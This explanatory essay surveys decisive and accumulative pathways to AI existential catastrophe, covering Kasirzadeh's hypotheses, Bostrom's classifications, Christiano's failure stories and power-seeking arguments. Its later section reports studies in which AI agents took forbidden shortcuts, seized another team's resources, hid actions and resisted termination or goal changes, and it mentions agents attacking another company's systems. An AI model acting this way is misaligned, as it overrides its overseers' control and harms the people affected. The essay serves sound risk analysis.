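# Decisive and accumulative pathways to AI existential catastrophe

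## Two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one, and those who think it could disagree about how. In the older and better-known account, the catastrophe is a single abrupt event. Somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, and it has goals that conflict with human survival and overpowers humanity. In a newer account, many AI systems, none of which needs to be that powerful, cause smaller harms to jobs, elections, privacy, computer security and public trust. After years of this, a society is so fragile that a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse permanently.

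Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, named these two routes the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. In a philosophical analysis, she defines them, compares their structure and illustrates the slow, accumulative one with an invented scenario of five interacting harms. She ran no simulation but hopes others will.

### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. A genocide doesn't qualify because its scope is local, and the thinning of the ozone layer doesn't because people can recover from it or cope with it.

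Bostrom classes a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Most of the harm that people already blame on AI is also endurable in this sense, and much of it is local or personal. The accumulative hypothesis is in effect that enough endurable harms can interact and add up to a terminal one.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* criticises this habit. The terms differ because a risk can persist for a century without a catastrophe following.

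Three quite different outcomes meet the definition.

- **Extinction.** Bostrom imagines people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked.
- **Permanent collapse.** In an interview with Fitch, Ord described a disaster that destroys civilisation and also ruins the environment, so that the survivors can never rebuild and their descendants remain foragers forever.
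- **Permanent loss of control.** Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe an economy in which AI has replaced human labour and human decisions. Output grows, and people may live no worse than they do now, but they can no longer direct resources toward anything they want.

The last of these counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies or goes hungry, because the definition concerns what humanity could still become. People who permanently lose control of their economy, culture and governments lose most of that potential. Humans could also do this to one another without AI in charge. Ord's example is a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow.

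An existential catastrophe must still destroy most of humanity's potential, though Ord leaves the exact cut-off vague and allows for cases where the destruction is only "nearly complete" and some remote chance of recovery remains. A world that AI has made poorer, more unequal and less free does not meet this standard if its people can still repair it. Anyone who defends the accumulative hypothesis therefore has to show that the damage would be lasting as well as serious and widespread.

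The definition does not specify how quickly an existential catastrophe must happen, although Ord elsewhere describes one as a single decisive event. When he estimates the chance of catastrophe from a slow process such as climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, after which nobody can avert the outcome. That point may pass decades before the worst of the suffering, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

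### The two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh states the decisive hypothesis for superintelligence. On this view, the risk is that "abrupt large-scale events" could make humanity extinct or irreversibly reduce its potential.

On the accumulative hypothesis, existential risk from AI builds up over a long period through a series of "lower-severity disruptions". Together these wear down the global system's resilience "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse". The disruptions are what researchers usually call the social or ethical risks of AI: biased automated decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, systems nobody is accountable for, and strain on political and economic stability.

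That sentence contains several claims, and each could be false while the others are true. The harms must weaken society's ability to withstand shocks, not just hurt the people they fall on. They must also make one another worse. A shock must arrive while society is weak, and society must be unable to recover afterwards. A country could suffer this erosion for decades and never face the shock, or face it and recover.

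Kasirzadeh plotted both hypotheses on one graph of AI risk severity over time. A dashed line marks the level at which an existential catastrophe occurs. The decisive path jumps suddenly across this line. The accumulative path zigzags upward. Its small dips represent local recoveries, such as a successful reform or a steadying market, but the overall trend is toward greater fragility.

The graph is a sketch with no units on the time axis and no data behind either line, and she leaves the height of the threshold for others to work out. The zigzag makes the hypothesis hard to test while the process is under way. A few good years would not refute it, because the line has dips, and a few bad years would not confirm it, because ordinary history also goes up and down. Only the long-run trend distinguishes a society that is wearing out from one with ordinary troubles.

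### Resilience, thresholds and feedback in one household

The vocabulary of the accumulative hypothesis comes from the study of complex systems, but a family budget has all the same parts.

A family with $3,000 in savings can pay for a $900 car repair and carry on. Their resilience, meaning the largest shock they can absorb and still return to normal, is roughly $3,000. Suppose that over two years the rent rises, an employer cuts one parent's hours and a child needs dental work, and their savings drop to $300. Their resilience has fallen by nine-tenths, but nothing looks different from outside because the family still pays the rent on time and both parents still go to work.

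Then the car breaks down. The family cannot pay for the repair, the parent who drives to work loses the job, and the rent goes unpaid. The breakdown is the triggering event. The threshold is the level of stress beyond which a system shifts into a different and worse state. This household crosses it when it can no longer afford something it needs to keep earning. The failure then spreads from car to job to home, which makes it a cascade. Two years earlier, the same $900 bill would have been only a nuisance, so the breakdown only partly explains the eviction.

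Late fees and interest make next month's shortfall bigger, which leads to more late fees. This is reinforcing feedback, in which a harm makes further harm more likely. But the family may notice the shrinking balance early, cancel a holiday and take on extra shifts. This is balancing feedback, in which a harm prompts a response that reduces it. Whether the savings run out depends on which feedback is stronger.

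Many households live close to such a threshold. The US Federal Reserve (2026) reported that 63 percent of American adults would cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent. More than a third would not, though most of them will never lose their homes over a car repair. Low resilience makes a collapse possible, but it takes a particular shock at a particular time to cause one.

The comparison fails in one respect, because a family in trouble can turn to relatives, a bankruptcy court or the state, while a global society would have nobody outside it to turn to. This may make a global collapse harder to reverse, though it doesn't show that one would be permanent.

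### Where the pathways differ

Kasirzadeh finds three differences between the pathways by treating the world as a set of connected subsystems, chiefly economic, political and military, and examining how a disturbance moves through them.

The two pathways differ in how many sources the disturbance has, and in whether any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On the decisive pathway, the only source is a superintelligence with dangerous goals. On the accumulative pathway, many AI systems in different hands each do damage that is local and perhaps minor at first. Kasirzadeh notes that a narrow system with extremely dangerous abilities could also cause a decisive catastrophe, so the distinction does not depend on how intelligent the systems are.

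The two pathways also differ in how damage spreads. A superintelligence with access to computing, factories and energy grids could quickly reach every subsystem that matters. Ordinary AI systems affect particular institutions and people, so their harms spread through particular connections. Trading software disrupts financial markets, for example, and fake videos disrupt elections. These harms compound one another only where they overlap, such as when a public that has learned to distrust official statements has to respond to a cyberattack on the power grid. Much of the case for the accumulative pathway depends on how often harms overlap and how much this amplifies them.

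Finally, the two pathways differ in how the catastrophe develops. The decisive pathway runs in one direction and speeds up. More computing power makes a superintelligence more capable, and greater capability helps it acquire more computing power. Kasirzadeh sees no check on this growth comparable to the one on predators, whose numbers fall when they eat too much of their prey. On the accumulative pathway, checks exist at the start but weaken over time. In her example, a government increases surveillance of its citizens, they resist, and it responds with still more surveillance, until the democratic institutions that might have restrained it are too weak to do so. Each new disruption then becomes more likely to add to the instability than to prompt a repair.

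A decisive catastrophe might give little visible sign before it begins, whereas an accumulative one would follow years of observable damage, each piece of it easy to dismiss as tolerable. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against the decisive pathway. For the accumulative pathway, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find.

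### An addition to the decisive view

Kasirzadeh treats the decisive and accumulative pathways as complementary and would have governments guard against both. She sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This does not show that the two are equally likely, which would take evidence about how strongly the harms interact and how well societies recover. She also mentions a weaker version of the accumulative hypothesis, in which the harms lead to a global catastrophe that is not existential. Someone could accept that version and still doubt that the damage would be permanent. She allows that there may be other pathways that fit neither description.

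Kasirzadeh posted the paper as a preprint on 15 January 2024, made a small update that February and posted a substantial revision on 17 January 2025. *Philosophical Studies* published it later that year.

Other researchers soon took up the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, includes a "gradual or accumulative loss of control" in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. Its example is a scenario of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes both ideas, also groups them together. The two ideas have much in common, but a society could gradually lose control to AI without the sudden collapse that Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes.

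Kasirzadeh acknowledges that a growing number of scholars had already considered pathways other than a sudden AI takeover, and Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks included catastrophes that unfold slowly.

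## How earlier writers classified sudden and slow catastrophes

In 2002, Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. He took "bang" and "whimper" from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper". He defined every category except bangs in terms of posthumanity, his word for a future society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater physical and mental powers than people have now. He thinks humans might one day become such beings, and that permanently losing the chance would be an existential catastrophe.

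### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom calls it a bang when intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a "relatively sudden disaster", whether accidental or deliberate. One of his examples is a terrorist who engineers a deadly virus that stays dormant for a long time. He points to Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

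In a crunch, humans survive but can never develop into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after using up the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals, leaving the survivors too little to rebuild with. A crunch can also happen without a collapse, for instance if a world government stops progress and has surveillance good enough to defeat every revolt.

Bostrom defines a shriek as a posthuman future that realises only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". He imagines the first upload, a human mind copied into a computer, making itself more and more intelligent and preventing anyone else from doing the same. The future then reflects the preferences of one selfish person.

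In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value. Bostrom's main example is competition among digital minds, which could copy themselves almost instantly and so would evolve far faster than people do. A mind that uses resources for play, or for anything else that people value but that produces nothing, has less left for growth than a rival that doesn't. The rivals win in the long run, and they may not be conscious. A society could tax them to protect the playful minds, but societies that refused to do so would outgrow those that did. Bostrom concludes that avoiding this whimper may require a single world authority, such as a democratic world government.

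Such a decline might take a very long time, but people alive today could still decide whether it happens. Once the competition or a race to colonise space begins, it may be impossible to halt. Bostrom suspects that the only feasible way to avoid a whimper is to prevent these processes from starting.

In 2002, Bostrom judged a crunch much less likely than a bang, though he said crunches would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He gave shrieks a "substantial probability" and the evolutionary whimper a significant one. He ranked the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanomachines as the most likely bang and a badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most likely. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. These estimates are one person's guesses, more useful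 for showing how he thought than as probabilities.

Bostrom also gave a reason to distrust such guesses. People get much of their sense of which futures are realistic from films and novels, whose writers choose futures that make good stories. He calls the resulting error good-story bias, and suggests correcting for it by placing more confidence in boring hypotheses and less in dramatic ones.

The bias Bostrom describes towards scenarios that make good stories partly supports taking slow catastrophes seriously, because thirty years of institutional decay would make a dull story. But his example of a neglected, boring scenario is a sudden one, in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. The bias favours stories with heroes and a fight, whether they are fast or slow. Correcting for it should lower our confidence in a war against robots, but it doesn't show how much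 to raise our confidence in a gradual collapse.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom revised the scheme, replacing posthumanity with technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that a civilisation could feasibly achieve. Human extinction now means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches it, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In a subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

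The 2013 definitions leave out speed, so they count the slow dying out of present-day humanity as extinction. The 2002 scheme had no category for it. A bang had to be fairly sudden, a crunch had to leave survivors, and the other categories, including the gradual whimper, required posthumans.

*Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field, describes Bostrom's definitions as still the most popular and calls them "techno-utopian". This complaint matters most for crunches and permanent stagnation. A stable society that stays at roughly today's level of technology forever is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's standard, though plenty of people would be content to live in it. Almost anyone would call a collapse into permanent destitution a catastrophe.

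### Weak societies and small shocks

Bostrom's lists consist mostly of things that could happen to humanity. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, ask what condition society is in when they happen. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness within human systems, and exposure is the contact between that weakness and the hazard. An earthquake is a hazard, a village's badly built houses make it vulnerable, and its location in an earthquake zone exposes it. If any of these were zero, the risk would be zero too. Nobody can calculate a risk this way in practice, but Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to how risk scholars think, describes such equations as a concise way to show what a risk consists of.

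A physics experiment that made the whole region around Earth uninhabitable would kill everyone however well they had prepared, so only the hazard would matter. Liu and colleagues are more interested in the opposite case, in which society is so vulnerable that a minor shock starts its collapse. They still keep the hazard in the formula, because something must trigger the collapse. The trigger could be many small events that nobody notices.

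They use categories from law to sort many vulnerabilities by how people came to have them. The world's lack of an asteroid defence is an omission. Centralised electricity grids that a solar flare could knock out are an example of negligence. Other vulnerabilities are intentional. The United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false, accepting some risk of accidental war to make its deterrent more credible.

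Their passage on AI, which predates Kasirzadeh's preprint by six years, comes close to the accumulative hypothesis. They suggest that job losses from automation, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could together make people anxious about technology and distrustful of regulators. Governments might then pass rushed laws at home and cooperate less abroad, which would leave humanity less able to handle other dangers, such as engineered diseases and climate change.

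Liu and colleagues say that slow, complex routes to catastrophe may be more likely than a single sudden event, but they don't estimate the probability of either. Their evidence is historical, and the writers they cite describe collapses at different speeds. Jared Diamond says that civilisations can collapse slowly, while Niall Ferguson describes civilisations that seem stable until a slight disturbance brings them down. Both can be right if civilisations weaken slowly and then fall quickly, which is what the accumulative hypothesis predicts. However, these collapses were limited, and humanity survived all of them.

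Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), cite research suggesting that ecological communities had already lost resilience before an asteroid or volcanic eruptions destroyed them. If that is right, even mass extinctions, the standard example of sudden catastrophe, began slowly.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. For example, if nobody has the technology to deflect a large asteroid, its impact raises dust that winds carry around the world, blocking sunlight for long enough to ruin the global food supply. The paper includes the spreading mechanism because damage confined to one region, such as a local crop failure, would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

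Failures can spread through air and water, through self-copying things such as viruses and computer worms, and through human networks such as air travel. Avin and colleagues describe a cyberattack that spreads at the speed of digital communication, shuts down health and security systems, and disrupts mines and power plants. AI harms of this sort could plausibly become global. The route is less obvious for biased decisions in one country's courts or job losses in another's towns, so anyone who includes these in an accumulative catastrophe needs to explain how the damage would cross borders.

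Their method also helps identify defences that work against several dangers at once. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all cause mass starvation by blocking sunlight, so a way to grow food in the dark would help against all three. Prevention often fails for mundane reasons. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

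Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones to explain why slow dangers get less attention. In Cooke's summary, a sexy risk belongs clearly to particular academic disciplines, strikes within hours or at most a few years, and has advanced technology as its cause or its cure. Asteroid strikes and hostile AI takeovers are examples. An unsexy risk falls between disciplines, builds up gradually and comes mainly from how people behave. Her main example is overpopulation.

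People miss gradual damage partly because of what Diamond called creeping normalcy. Each year is only slightly worse than the last, so people adjust their idea of what is normal and never notice the total change. In the recorded talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann (2019) adds that people tend to play such risks down or treat them as something else.

Accumulating AI harms don't fit neatly into either of Kuhlemann's categories. They are messy and gradual, but they involve advanced technology, and newspapers constantly cover them as separate problems of privacy, employment or fraud. Her argument would explain why few people add them up. It isn't evidence that the total is large, and since it concerns global catastrophes in general, it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

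### Christiano's two AI failures

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied Eliot's contrast to AI. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he says that failure will probably differ from the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity. He offers a slow story and a sudden one, both of which assume that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their creators want.

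In the slow story, which he calls going out with a whimper, machine learning makes society much better at getting "what we can measure". In Ben Pace's summary of the post, people let AI systems run more and more of healthcare, law and business, and train them to improve measurable results. Reported crime falls, and GDP and life-satisfaction ratings rise, but the conditions these figures are supposed to measure get no better. People gradually lose any independent way to check. By then, giving up AI would mean living a more extreme version of Amish life, which hardly anyone would consider.

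On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to delegating the world's work to 100 billion new employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

The sudden story, "going out with a bang", begins with the same growing dependence. Training searches through a huge number of possible systems, and some of those it produces seek influence for themselves. They mostly behave well, because people keep useful systems running. Now and then one fails blatantly, such as an automated company that runs off with the money, and people fix the problem. Automation continues until society could not recover from many systems failing at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures, and afterwards people find they can't get rid of the systems responsible.

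In the comments under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers would overlook that both stories end with AI systems in control of military force. Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state. He also said that the slow phase could be brief, with perhaps a year or so between things going wrong and an outright takeover by robots. He had focused on this phase because it includes people's last chance to change the outcome. Shulman doubted that an intermediate state would last even that long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the rest, while people who had lost the power to fix things would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano's slow failure could thus be over within a few years, whereas Kasirzadeh has a much longer build-up in mind.

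Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that a vivid story about one AI risk would stick in readers' minds and crowd out other risks, which is similar to Bostrom's concern about good stories. The other risks Wei Dai listed included AI-powered persuasion strong enough to leave all humans "effectively insane".

### Causes and outcomes

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe the boring apocalypse of Liu and colleagues as "a drawn-out whimper". The description fits Eliot's sense of the word but not Bostrom's, because Bostrom's whimpers happen to a posthuman civilisation. A gradual collapse of today's civilisation would happen to ordinary humans, and if some of them survived but never rebuilt, it would be a crunch in Bostrom's terms.

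Bostrom classifies outcomes, while the distinction between decisive and accumulative pathways classifies causes, so the two are easy to confuse. In his 2002 paper, a superintelligence with faulty goals can produce a bang, if it kills everybody, or a shriek, if it takes over and realises those goals in a posthuman world. Either outcome can also have other causes.

| Outcome | Decisive cause | Accumulative cause |
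|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct (a bang, if sudden) | A superintelligence kills everyone | Weakened governments fail to contain an engineered pandemic |
| Humans survive but never develop further (crunch) | An AI-run attack destroys civilisation, and the survivors never rebuild | Years of smaller AI harms leave society so fragile that a financial crash ends it, and the survivors never rebuild |
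| A posthuman world achieves very little of what it could (shriek) | The first superintelligence imposes its owners' values on everyone | Many AI systems, competing and merging, gradually fix poor values in place |
| A posthuman civilisation decays (whimper) | Hard to fill, because a whimper is gradual by definition | Competition slowly eliminates what people value |

Cooke describes a hypothetical case that belongs in the top right of the grid. Climate change, inequality and social division, which AI-powered misinformation has made worse, drive a group of terrorists to release several engineered pathogens at airports. Dysfunctional governments respond too late and everyone dies. Cooke asks whether that was "extinction from synthetic biology". The outcome is a bang, but the pathogens are only part of the cause.

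Christiano's stories are harder to classify. In the sudden one, AI systems seize power, as on the decisive pathway, but the story also involves many separate systems, years of growing dependence and an outside shock. In the slow one, people may live on without control over their future. That is a crunch if they never develop further, and perhaps a shriek if an AI-run civilisation spreads through space and counts as posthuman. Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify for the same reason.

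Bostrom's opinion that crunches are much less likely than bangs is weak evidence against the accumulative pathway. An accumulative catastrophe need not be a crunch, since it can end in extinction. The crunches he had in mind also came from exhausted resources, a static social order, genetic decline or technical difficulty, and he did not consider one in which technology slowly weakens the institutions that keep a society working.

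## How a single powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe

In the decisive pathway, somebody builds a very capable AI system whose goals conflict with human survival. The system gains resources and influence, and people try but fail to correct it or switch it off. The resulting catastrophe is permanent. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, found 14 versions of this reasoning from 12 speakers.

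The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the leading versions of this argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act for themselves, and people will have strong incentives to do so. It also holds that aligned systems, whose goals match what people want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. On this account, some misaligned systems will seek power over people until humanity has lost all control, which will be an existential catastrophe.

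Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the rest. For example, if a model breaks rules in a test, we learn something about its goals but not whether people could stop a stronger model.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. If the thesis is right, greater intelligence will not by itself make an AI care about people.

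Developers do not choose goals at random, so it doesn't follow that dangerous goals are likely. Gallow considers it a fair point that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want.

Training can still go wrong, sometimes because developers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn a goal that only happens to match the intended one during training. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

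Thorstad doubts that such failures would lead to a willingness to disempower humanity. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how it would behave as an agent with real powers, because a model could know why an action is wrong and take it anyway.

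According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for achieving almost any final goal. The intermediate goals Bostrom lists are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore be dangerous without any malice.

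### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it would have a reason to kill them. Their bodies also contain matter that it could turn into paperclips.

The story has the three features that Kasirzadeh attributes to the decisive pathway: one source, pervasive reach and no counterbalance. The superintelligence first takes control of computing resources, which gives it influence over the economy, and then takes control of infrastructure. When people resist, its responses also disrupt social and political life, and each gain leaves people less able to intervene.

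These are all assumptions of the story. A real system would at first depend on electricity, chips and data centres that people run, and rival AI systems might work against it. The story is most convincing if the system becomes far more powerful than everyone else before anyone reacts.

### How much power would an AI seek?

Power can be useful for most goals even if most agents don't seek it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

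Some researchers have tried to support the thesis with mathematics. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the value it places on each outcome is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best outcome it can reach is worth 1/2 on average if it shuts down and 3/4 if it stays on. It will prefer to shut down in only one case out of four. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, that most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping more options open.

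Thorstad objects that this depends on how we count outcomes. He imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that these states are much the same, then we can't learn much from counting states about whether it would resist shutdown either.

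Gallow also considers an agent with random goals. He finds that it tends to leave less to chance, keep its goals unchanged and prefer options that give it more choices later, but that it has no general tendency to seek survival, greater intelligence or resources. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone milk as quickly as possible would be irrational to take over the world first.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that on several versions of this definition, agents with random goals tend to prefer having more power. But many real choices cannot be ranked by power in this way. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants a better chance of the few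 good ones.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No other position is better for an agent, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for total control and seeking it is risky. So the argument is strongest for a system that already has a good chance of overpowering everyone, and weaker at explaining how a system would reach that position.

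### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make perhaps the strongest recent case for the danger by asking how humanity would survive. They describe four main ways this could happen. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI did arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone.

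They expect AI goals to conflict with human ones for ordinary reasons. Companies will want AI workers that help them beat other companies. AI systems and people will compete for scarce resources, and people will try to control systems that may resist. If an AI had no interest in people and left the Earth, the problem would remain, because developers would then build a more useful one.

They doubt oversight because they think it would have to work for thousands of years. If oversight had a 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years would be about 63 percent. Human overseers and shutdown switches can both fail, and safeguards may lag behind new abilities for a while.

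If each of the four ways of surviving has a 50 percent chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the result falls to 0.01 percent, and if each has a 10 percent chance, it rises to about 66 percent. These inputs are guesses, and the results vary so widely that the method does little to settle how likely destruction is. It does show that anyone who considers the danger negligible needs to be very confident in at least one of the four, or fairly confident in several.

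Svarc objects in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not entail destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but they do not usually wipe one another out. Instrumental convergence does not establish how much power an AI would seek or what else it might value. A very capable AI could have many goals, including avoiding violence or deferring to people. Svarc argues that to show it would probably destroy humanity, one would have to show that doing so serves a wide range of plausible goals better than any alternative.

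Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that fear of what their rivals could do to them partly keeps countries in check, but humanity might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also suggested that AI systems may live under hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them, take the products of their work and frustrate their goals, and that this would give them more reason to seize power. Their argument requires only that such considerations make alignment somewhat less likely to succeed.

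The point about deterrence removes one reason for an AI system to show restraint, but it doesn't explain why the system would want to cause destruction. Hostile conditions could give it a motive, depending on how people treat AI. Svarc seems right that instrumental convergence does not make destruction the default outcome, but the risk could still be serious.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers another reason for doubt. In its model, even a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that is stronger than humans may prefer trade to theft. If people produce little, there is little to steal, so a patient superintelligence may pay them in advance for what it wants. This protects people only if the superintelligence wants things they make, whereas a paperclip maximiser would want the atoms in their bodies.

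The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed another way humanity might survive, in which well-behaved AI systems restrain dangerous ones, a check that the paperclip story lacks. Cappelen and colleagues accept this possibility but note that the dangerous systems might be more capable, or that destroying humanity might be easy for them even if other systems opposed them.

### What current models do

Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents overstep their instructions to gain an advantage. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud-computing credits without approval. Each model ran eight versions of each task three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

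The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, so some of the 86 runs may not have broken any rule. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models were therefore more likely to break rules when they could not finish the job otherwise. This fits instrumental reasoning, but the researchers say it need not reflect strategic planning against people.

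Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven leading models in charge of maintaining a simulated computer system, across 2,800 tasks. They looked for signs of models taking more access or resources than a task needed, hiding their actions or resisting termination. After correcting the automated scoring against human judgments, they estimated that the rate of such behaviour ranged from 0 to about 5 percent, depending on the model. As a check, they also explicitly told models to seek power, and their method detected it every time.

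Other problems were more pronounced, including the models' resistance to changes in their goals. Azarm and colleagues count this separately from power-seeking, but Bostrom lists keeping one's goals unchanged as a convergent aim, and it affects whether people could correct a powerful system.

These rates come from tests of single agents doing short tasks. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation, so low rates in small tests do not rule out serious incidents.

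A decisive takeover would also require an AI to pursue the wrong goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies randomly between attempts. The balance changes with model size in different ways across experiments, and they conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to remove the randomness. They expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. Repeated accidents would fit the accumulative pathway better than the decisive one.

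### Single cause, speed and finality

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's claim that an existential catastrophe must "by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history". In this sense any existential catastrophe is decisive, including one at the end of a long decline. Kasirzadeh's decisive pathway is also abrupt and has a single cause, but these features need not go together.

A sudden, permanent catastrophe could have many causes. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human intelligence controlling much of the economy and many weapons. Competition between these systems and humans could destroy humanity even if no single system were powerful enough to do so.

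A single cause can also work slowly. In their reply to another critic, Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems might gather power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once. In that case the systems' power builds up over time, whereas on the accumulative pathway damage to society does. A system that behaved well while people gave it more and more responsibility might do little visible harm until the end.

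A fast catastrophe with one cause isn't necessarily final either. An AI system could cause an enormous disaster and then stop working, leaving survivors free to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why none of them could survive or adapt.

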